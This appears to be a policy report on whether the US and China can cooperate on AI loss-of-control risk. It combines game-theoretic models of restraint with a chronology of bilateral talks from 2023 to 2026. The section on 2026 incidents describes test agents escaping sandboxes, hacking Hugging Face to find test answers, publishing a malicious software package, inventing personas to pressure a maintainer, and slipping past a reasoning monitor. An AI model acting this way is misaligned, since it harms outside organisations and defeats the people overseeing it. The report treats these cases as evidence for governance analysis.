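# Security Cooperation on AI Risk Between Rival Powers, and Who Is Kept Out of Writing the Rules

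## Why rivals have a reason to cooperate on loss of control, and what exclusion changes

Rival states sometimes cooperate on security while still competing. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for verifying nuclear arms agreements. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as a precedent for artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China, the leading rivals in AI, both want the strongest systems, and both would suffer if people lost control of such a system, whichever country it came from. Whether they can exercise restraint together depends in part on who writes the rules, since a government has less reason to follow rules that others wrote without it.

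### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems are acting outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. A system that does something nobody asked for meets only the first condition if its operator then switches it off.

Misuse and military accidents are separate dangers from loss of control. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write malware controls the tool, and the remedies are policing and limits on access. In a military accident, an armed force deliberately deploys an AI system, say to sort radar warnings, and the system makes a mistake. The force can still withdraw the system, but the worry is what the other side does in the meantime.

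Officials and experts often conflate loss of control with other AI risks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, counts individuals' growing ability to make biological or nuclear weapons among the results of losing control, though this would ordinarily be called misuse. It also notes that many different definitions circulate in China. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), written from Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses a clearer scheme from the International AI Safety Report, which divides risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as lost jobs. Loss of control belongs under malfunction. The distinction matters because two governments could agree to keep AI away from terrorists without addressing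 loss of control.

Borders offer little protection against an AI system that escapes human control, because it can work over computer networks, using stolen passwords, taking over servers abroad and planting code that strangers download. Xiao adds that an AI failure that disrupts another country's systems may look like a deliberate attack, and a government with little time and little trust may retaliate before it learns otherwise. A malfunction can therefore set off a military crisis even if no armed force was using the system.

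Beijing may feel this more strongly than its public statements suggest. The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders believe they have their own laboratories under control, and that they most fear an uncontrollable model rushed out by an American company under pressure from investors. This is a guess about a closed government, but if it is right, China has a selfish reason to care how American firms test their models, and events in the summer of 2026 gave it grounds for concern.

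### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models being tested on their hacking skill had reached the internet from an environment meant to be sealed. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI published a fuller account a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The systems were agents, meaning AI models that plan and act over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI had set most of them to work alone, but since May some had been leaving one another notes in a shared software store. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the store and wiped the notes, but the people in charge did not understand what the notes were for. By 8 July the agents were running a new message board. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no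 OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for a way to cheat. Some noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but the attack continued. Over several days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. Hugging Face had meanwhile been fighting the intrusion with a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Xiao, who identifies the Chinese developer as Z.ai, sees the episode as a sign of how much countries need one another when AI fails unexpectedly.

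Anthropic, another American developer, then searched its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which it published on 30 July, reported three break-ins. A fourth, from January, was found in August. Each time, the instructions said that the company's Claude model had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

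Anthropic at first attributed this mainly to operational failure, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The company had changed its mind by September, after its researchers reran the episode from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behaviour misaligned, meaning not what the model's developers intended, and says the model reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly.

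*Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and an OpenAI model for the other two. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, and, when someone objected, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. American companies developed both models, so Britain encountered the problem just by testing another country's AI.

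Meta also admitted to a breach in August (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*), and Google did so in September. According to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May and stopped when it recognised that they were real. The contractor running those tests says it told the laboratories concerned in late July, about seven weeks before the public heard.

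These cases partly meet the definition. Agents did things that no person had directed, in OpenAI's case for days. But people regained control once they noticed, and AISI needed only an hour to do so. The testers had also asked for hacking and had removed safeguards that are in the versions customers use. In its four cases, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task, and it thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use.

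Governments should worry more about how hard these incidents were to detect. Anthropic learned of its January break-in about seven months late. When it tested new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, the software missed the Mythos 5 episode because, based on that reasoning, it classified the episode as causing no real harm. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists from around the world, finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot" and expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. If so, the next agent involved in such an incident could just as easily come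 from a Chinese developer.

### Two countries with most of the machines

Restraint by only a few states would matter. According to the United Nations panel, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers was in the United States in 2025, 15% was in China and 10% was elsewhere. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The American lead over China is therefore five to one in computing power but less than two to one in notable models. China has reason to resent a freeze that would keep it behind, and it is close enough to the United States that its refusal would matter.

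Private firms produced 91% of those notable models. A government that promises restraint is therefore making a promise for companies that are racing one another at home, and a foreign government has to judge whether the first can keep that promise.

### When restraint pays: an illustrative example

Simple game theory shows why a shared danger may still fail to produce cooperation. Countries A and B each choose either to race or to show restraint, which means slowing the most dangerous development until safety work catches up. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

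| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries. A country that races alone gains a lead but lives with the danger its own system creates, so its payoff is 3. The country that held back faces the same danger without the lead and gets 0. If both race, both face the danger but neither falls behind, so each gets 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome but restrains itself only if it expects the other to do the same.

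A's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B restraining itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* to A, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to exceed 2/3. At 60% confidence A races, even though it would prefer that neither side did, and B, reasoning the same way, races too.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made almost exactly this argument in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken at face value, his claim is about *p*. Developers have used similar logic to support a conditional slowdown. Anthropic, for example, supports pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up, provided it is coordinated and verifiable.

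The political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed this kind of problem in his 1978 paper *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes likelier when mutual restraint is worth more, when exploiting the other side is worth less, when being exploited hurts less, and when each side has better grounds to expect cooperation. Each of these conditions has a counterpart in the table. Suppose inspections would reveal B's racing early enough for A to respond, so that A's worst outcome rises from 0 to 1. The threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Or suppose the break-ins of 2026 persuade A's government that racing is more dangerous than it had thought, and it lowers the values it assigns to racing alone and to a two-sided race to 2 and 1. Now A needs only a one-in-three chance that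 B will hold back. A frightening incident can thus reduce the trust needed for cooperation, provided the government believes the report of it.

### What exclusion does to the sum

Suppose A and its friends write the rules of restraint without B. The rules may suit the working habits of A's companies, put inspectors in B's data centres before anyone else's, or give B no say in later changes. B still gains from mutual restraint, but less than before, say 3.4 instead of 4. If mutual restraint is worth *v* to B, then B does better by holding back only if it thinks the probability that A will do the same is above 2/(*v* − 1). That threshold rises from about 0.67 to about 0.83. If *v* falls to 3, restraint is no better for B than racing even if B is certain that A will hold back. Below 3, B does better by racing whatever A does, so reassurance about A's restraint no longer helps.

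A can also do B's calculation. Knowing that B now requires more confidence before it will show restraint, A has reason to think B's restraint is less likely, and A's estimate of that likelihood may fall below the 2/3 that A itself requires. The state that wrote the rules can therefore lose their benefit even if the rules stay the same.

Chinese state television made a complaint of this type before talks planned for September 2026. In a post that the Center for American Progress quotes in translation, the broadcaster demanded that Washington first prove its rules "equally effective against its own companies." The think tank thinks American practice already meets much of the demand, since Washington had restricted releases by American developers while leaving Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) alone. That may be right, but B's decision depends on what its government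 believes *v* to be.

Admitting the rival can also weaken the rules. A new member with a veto may insist on vaguer definitions, fewer inspections or later deadlines, which would leave everyone less protected. If admitting B lowers the value of mutual restraint to 3.4 for all, every member faces the 0.83 threshold that only B faced when it was excluded, and exclusion was the better policy. If the rules weaken less, and restraint is still worth 3.7 to each side, the threshold is about 0.74 for both. Admission is then better, because restraint has to suit both countries and the more reluctant one now faces a threshold of 0.74 instead of 0.83. Whether to include a rival is therefore an empirical question, which depends on how far the rules would weaken compared with how much the rival resents exclusion.

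### When the game is worse than that

This argument assumes that racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Some officials and executives disagree, because they think whoever gets the most powerful AI first would gain a lasting military and economic lead. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get from mutual restraint. Trust doesn't solve this, because a state that expects its rival to hold back can get its highest payoff by racing.

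Repeating the game is a standard way out. If each state can see what the other did in earlier rounds, both can threaten to race permanently after a single betrayal. With these payoffs, the threat deters a state that values the next round more than a third as much as the present one, which is a low bar in theory. But the threat depends on quick detection, and in 2026 developers took months to discover what had happened inside their own test environments. It also depends on there being a next round, and a decisive lead or a real loss of control might prevent one.

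Nobody outside the two governments can be certain which game they think they are playing. Bessent's remark is consistent with either. The Center for American Progress offers the same two readings of it, that a change in Chinese behaviour might alter the American calculation, or that the calculation might stay the same whatever China does.

### Relative gains

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about why states reject deals that would benefit them. Joseph Grieco argued in a 1988 article that states care about how much their partners gain as well as how much they gain themselves. A state may reject an agreement that makes both sides richer if it would gain less than its partner, because that partner could later become an enemy. In Grieco's formula, a state's satisfaction equals its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which the other state's payoff exceeds it. The coefficient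 *k* measures sensitivity to this gap and is higher between rivals than between allies.

The formula changes the payoff for racing alone to 3 + 3*k* and the payoff for being left behind to −3*k*. The payoffs when both countries do the same thing stay as they were. The threshold becomes 2/3 + *k*. With *k* at 0.1, a state needs about 77% confidence that its rival will show restraint, and once *k* passes 1/3 the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the material stakes haven't changed. Exclusion raises the threshold further. An outsider that gets 3.4 from mutual restraint while the rule-writers get 4 cares about getting less than they do as well as about its own loss, and a *k* of 0.1 raises its threshold from 0.83 to 0.98.

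In 1991, Robert Powell objected to treating *k* as a fixed part of a state's character. In Powell's model, states care only about their own payoffs, and they worry about relative gains when a rival could use its gains to attack successfully. When starting a war would do a state more harm than good, that worry fades and the states can cooperate again. This version is more useful for AI because it focuses on what a deal gives the rival. One obstacle to joint safety research that Bucknall and colleagues list is a leading state's fear that its rival will come away with improved capabilities. A shared method for catching deceptive models raises that fear much more if it also helps to build stronger ones.

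### Exclusion and denial

Exclusion from rule-making and denial of technology are different policies, though people often treat them as one. Exclusion means keeping a state, or its firms and experts, out of the body that writes rules, or giving it a lesser role there. Denial means withholding goods or know-how. The American controls on selling advanced chips to China, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as designed to protect an American lead in AI, are denial. China can be subject to them and still have a seat where rules are discussed, as it did in Geneva in July 2026, when the United Nations brought all 193 member states into a single dialogue on AI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Poorer countries commonly have access to the technology but no seat. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, most of them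 in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Many of them can use the models, under standards and safeguards that others set.

Exclusion and denial also affect the calculation differently. Exclusion lowers what a state gets from mutual restraint. Denial first lowers what it gets from racing, since it races with worse equipment. If B's payoffs for racing fall to 2.5 when it races alone and 1.5 when both race, its threshold falls to 1/2. That is the best argument for chip controls as an aid to restraint. But restraint under an embargo may also keep B in second place, and if this lowers its payoff for mutual restraint to 3, the threshold rises to 3/4, above where it began. The Chinese broadcaster's other condition for talks was a distinction between genuine security threats and "merely technological competition", in effect a request that safety rules not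 be used as another form of denial.

Exclusion comes in degrees. A state may not be invited at all, or it may attend as an observer that can listen and perhaps speak but not vote. The drafters may consult it late, when only the wording is still open to change. Or it may be bound by rules it had no vote on, as when its companies must meet a foreign standard to sell abroad. A state can also stay away by choice or turn down a seat because of the conditions attached, in which case its later conduct is little evidence of the effects of shutting a country out.

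Four questions therefore apply to every case, from nuclear exports to Wi-Fi:

1. Who wrote the rules?
2. Which state was left out, and by whose choice?
3. What did the outsider then do?
4. What did letting it in cost, or what would it have cost?

The third question needs care where a state was both denied goods and excluded from the committee, because a state that builds its own missiles or chips after an embargo may be doing so to replace the goods rather than because it objects to being excluded. The fourth is the hardest because the drawbacks of admitting a rival can't be observed where it was never admitted. The best available estimate comes from similar bodies that did admit one.

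## The American and Chinese governments' talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments negotiate directly with each other on AI, so neither has to accept a text that the other drafted alone. Their talks therefore test what rivals can agree on when neither is excluded. Five meetings of the two presidents between 2023 and 2026 produced a statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a promise to build an alert line for AI incidents and, according to the American government, an understanding about military AI. Neither government has publicly accepted any limit on what its companies may develop.

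### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), an article in the state-run China Daily.

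The two governments wanted different things from the talks. The American team, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to discuss how to manage AI's security risks. China's science ministry, economic planners and internet regulator took part in a supporting role, but according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the poor result on this mismatch, saying that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

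No second round followed. The change of American president in January 2025 can't explain why the two governments held no talks in the preceding eight months. Xiao calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue while the technology advanced so fast.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only product of the period, and AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter issue from May 2026, credits the Geneva talks with producing it. MacCarthy and Schonander are less impressed. They argue that each government already wanted a human in charge of its own nuclear weapons, that neither made its restraint depend on the other's, and that they negotiated only when and where to announce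 it. If they are right, Lima was an easy case, because a country that prefers restraint whatever its rival does has no need to trust that rival. A country that slows its AI companies alone, however, may put itself at a serious disadvantage.

### Beijing, May 2026, and a late start

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent counted it among the trip's three most important achievements and said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had proposed going beyond preventing misuse, with a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries check their brakes before setting off.

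The American and Chinese governments signed nothing on AI in Beijing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). They also described their general relationship in different words. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) found that the White House had added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" to a phrase about strategic stability, and that the Chinese accounts left this out.

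Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, a timetable that Beijing never officially confirmed. They began in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York days before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that the announcement calling it the countries' first AI dialogue came from China's commerce ministry.

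Tariff negotiators had taken over the subject from security officials and diplomats. Bessent and He have the rank to get things done, which the Geneva delegations may have lacked. But they also argue about chips, and could end up trading concessions on AI risk and chips against each other. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned against such a bargain in July and asked for senior officials accompanied by people who know how to test a model.

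### Washington, September 2026: one agreement, two texts

On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI development must always be under human control. The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese account, a list of eight items, appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and on the website of the State Council, China's cabinet. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both.

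| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
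| **Alert line** | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). None of the eight Chinese items mentions this, and the Chinese government went on writing "AI". Three days after the American text came out, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). "SI" is thus just the administration's word for AI, and the two texts concern the same technology. The term could still cause trouble, because researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing break-in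 could argue that the agent responsible was not superintelligent.

The two texts match closely in substance, and both give little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two countries' armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal warmth (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Beijing had also changed its wording slightly. Its September list included "fairness and reciprocity", which it had left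 out in May, and added "respect" before them.

### Shenzhen, November 2026, and the undefined minimum

Bessent raised expectations before the next summit. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also repeated that the governments had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, but did not say that it was working.

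Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both of them thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed how to define them (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). They had therefore not agreed on any test that a model must pass or any ability that a developer must not build. On the same day Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it, so the minimum that the United States would accept may be very low.

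A day later Bessent was more definite. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both phrases, which amount to different promises. A rule for any military decision would cover a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator, while a rule for major actions probably would not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

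If Beijing reads the understanding as Bessent does, it extends the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to other forces. That would lower the risk of a military accident, but it would do nothing about an agent that breaks out of a company's test environment, because no armed force is using that agent.

Whether the exchange due by November took place depends on what the two governments meant by it. IANS took the wording to refer to the Shenzhen summit itself, and Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. On that reading, a conversation between the presidents would have met the deadline. But if the governments meant a session for officials to compare testing methods, there appears to be no public report of one by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

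### Chips, copied models and the charge of containment

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions apply to chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the talks. He said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

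American officials had been accusing China of theft all year. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo shortly before the summit alleging "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese entities to steal frontier AI from American companies. The main complaint concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. White House officials repeated the complaint in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3, and issued a security warning about distillation in September.

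China's grievance goes beyond chips. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown weaknesses in widely used software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems, and their number grew to 150 in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander see the April announcement as the turning point that revived official talks between the two governments about a common danger. But the exclusion of Chinese organisations also gave Beijing a new example of American safety measures that left China less protected.

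From Beijing's perspective, the pattern supports the charge in a Chinese state media article that Washington has confused AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. An American official can correctly reply that the chip controls are meant to preserve a military and economic lead and that nobody presents them as safety rules, but this hardly reassures a Chinese negotiator. If Washington openly wants China to stay behind, any proposal to slow down together may look like an easier way to keep it there. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this reasoning for open-weight models, and advise against using the talks to press China to restrict them.

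Rivalry between the two governments has not stopped their meetings on AI. China broke off military, law-enforcement and climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, but it went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after new chip controls. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the same pattern, in which the rivalry over chips, models and computing power has not eased but both sides still believe communication is worthwhile. The controls may limit what the meetings achieve, though there have been too few meetings to easily separate that effect from the effect of Trump's dislike of regulation.

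It is also unclear how much Washington could gain by relaxing the controls. Roytburg listed looser chip rules among Xi's main requests in September. Yet Bessent said in November that China was placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy under licence, because it was building its own industry. Beijing may want only the chips it is still barred from buying. But if it has decided not to rely on foreign chips at all, relaxing the controls would do little to persuade it to show restraint.

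### How much the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander propose limited talks. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they keep models inside safe environments and how they check them for hacking ability, help with weapons of mass destruction, and faults that could cripple critical infrastructure. Neither side would trade concessions, though red lines could come later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this "parallel" action because each country adopts safeguards that it wants for itself. Such talks can survive deep distrust because a government loses nothing if its rival ignores the advice.

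Technical exchange makes a race less dangerous but could also make one slightly more likely. In the assurance game, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, a two-sided race 2 and being left behind 0. Suppose that shared methods make everyone's systems somewhat safer, and so add 0.5 to every outcome in which somebody races. If both countries race anyway, both are better off than they would have been without the shared methods. But a government now needs to be 80% confident that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice, up from 67%.

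Others want the governments to bargain. Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, favours agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI and "modest constraints" on American AI. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to set red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies went further, signing an open letter that asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The signatories feared that AI would speed up its own development until people could no longer understand or control the results. They did not specify how pacing would work.

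The Center for American Progress turned this into an agenda for September. It argued that the two countries could pace AI development out of self-interest, without trusting each other. It reasoned that a rogue system that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's rule, so Beijing has its own reason to listen. The think tank wanted American officials to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, take Chinese questions, and then ask directly whether China would consider ways to slow development. The governments promised one of the five results it proposed, the alert line. They set a date for further talks but did not create a working group on pacing. The published AI passages contain no definition of a "genuine security threat", no commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and no joint presidential statement about losing control.

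Bessent argues that America cannot pause because China will not, and his argument deserves more consideration than advocates of pacing usually give it. A government that stops alone risks the worst outcome in the table, and Washington has no agreed way to inspect Chinese data centres and check whether Beijing has stopped too. The United States is also ahead, so by pausing it would give up an advantage that China does not have. Even Amodei, who announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, with "significant national security risk" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)).

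Bessent is predicting what China would do if asked, but nothing in the public record suggests that Washington has asked. He also treats slowing down as all or nothing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United Nations Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. A country well ahead can delay briefly without losing its lead. That month, Trump gave reporters a simpler reason for refusing: "Whoever wins with AI wins." If he means this literally, a Chinese promise to pause would only make racing more attractive.

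Sceptics about Beijing think the talks themselves are the danger. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, sets out their case without fully sharing it. In their view, China gains from long negotiations because taking part makes it look responsible and delays binding rules while its companies keep working. It can endorse "secure and controllable" AI and mean that foreigners should not control it. They add that Beijing has been slow to carry out past promises on trade and cyber theft, including one from 2015. Kimmel himself also doubts the more ambitious proposals, such as *Plan A*, under which AI training would pause by 2029. China is building up its nuclear forces towards parity and declining to negotiate while it is behind, and he thinks it may treat AI the same way.

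The record since May is consistent with stalling, but it doesn't show who is stalling. Kimmel himself says that both governments may want to talk without doing anything. It was the American leader who publicly ruled out strong regulation in Shenzhen. Washington could easily learn more by sending Beijing a draft of how the alert line should work, with named offices and a list of reportable events, and seeing how long the reply takes. Kimmel denies that the sceptics' points make cooperation hopeless, but the former officials he polled were much less hopeful about most topics than the experts in unofficial talks.

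### What Beijing says it wants

In a post before the September talks, Chinese state television set two conditions: real security threats must be distinguished from technological competition, and there must be proof that American rules bind American companies. It also called for third-party audits of those companies, naming Anthropic. The Center for American Progress quotes another Chinese proposal, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. That proposal goes further than anything the presidents have announced since.

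The think tank argues that the United States has mostly met the demand about its own companies. It cites two Anthropic models that the government took off the market for weeks and an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. These are real constraints, but the federal framework for checking models is secret, and people in the United States have had to sue to try to see it. A Chinese official therefore cannot confirm that it binds anyone. Publishing the framework would address much of the complaint without causing any American company to lose its lead.

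Scholars close to China's policy debate ask for less than the American advocates of pacing do. Xiao considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as joint rehearsals for an AI emergency. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua University, would extend the pledge on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and add detail on how it would work. He includes loss of control over AI agents among the risks the two countries should assess jointly. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity. In her view, China would share incident reports and testing methods but would not accept "being folded passively" into rules defined by Washington.

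Cai also objects to a closed club of technological powers and wants poorer countries included. She disagrees with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank in Beijing, which argues that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules. The bilateral talks follow the think tank's model. Washington and Beijing chose to leave everyone else out, including governments whose networks a runaway agent could enter just as easily. Admitting them would slow the talks and give the two main parties more to disagree about, but without them an alert line could go unused while an American or Chinese system did damage in a third country.

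An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, carries more weight than the views of these scholars, who do not speak for the government. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published there in November 2026, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is evidence against the idea that Beijing treats loss of control purely as an American pretext. If China's leaders believe the warning, they should also see less to gain from racing alone, and so need less confidence before restraint makes sense. Still, the party uses a theory journal to tell officials how to think about a subject, and Chinese negotiators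 have yet to make a matching proposal in public.

### Would anyone answer an alert?

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. It is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. For example, if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing treated the break-in as an attack.

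The two countries have tried something similar, a crisis line between their militaries called the Defense Telephone Link, and it failed in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the line. The Chinese military did not connect the call. Beijing said afterwards that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation because they had used force.

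The telephone line worked, but China stayed silent to show its anger because it felt that it was the injured party. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, China would feel at least as injured, and Washington would again be the one calling. The balloon incident also shows that an explanation may achieve little. China said that the balloon was a civilian weather craft blown off course, and Washington did not believe it. A claim that an AI agent had acted by itself would be just as convenient, and the government receiving it would have trouble checking it.

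A system of written alerts could reduce both problems. Technical staff could use it even while their leaders refuse to speak. If an alert lists the servers that the agent has entered and the passwords it has stolen, the recipient can verify those details on its own machines and begin shutting the agent out, without having to trust the sender's motives. The system would probably have to run between cybersecurity agencies, since armed forces have more reason to withhold contact as a signal. Neither government has said who will staff the channel.

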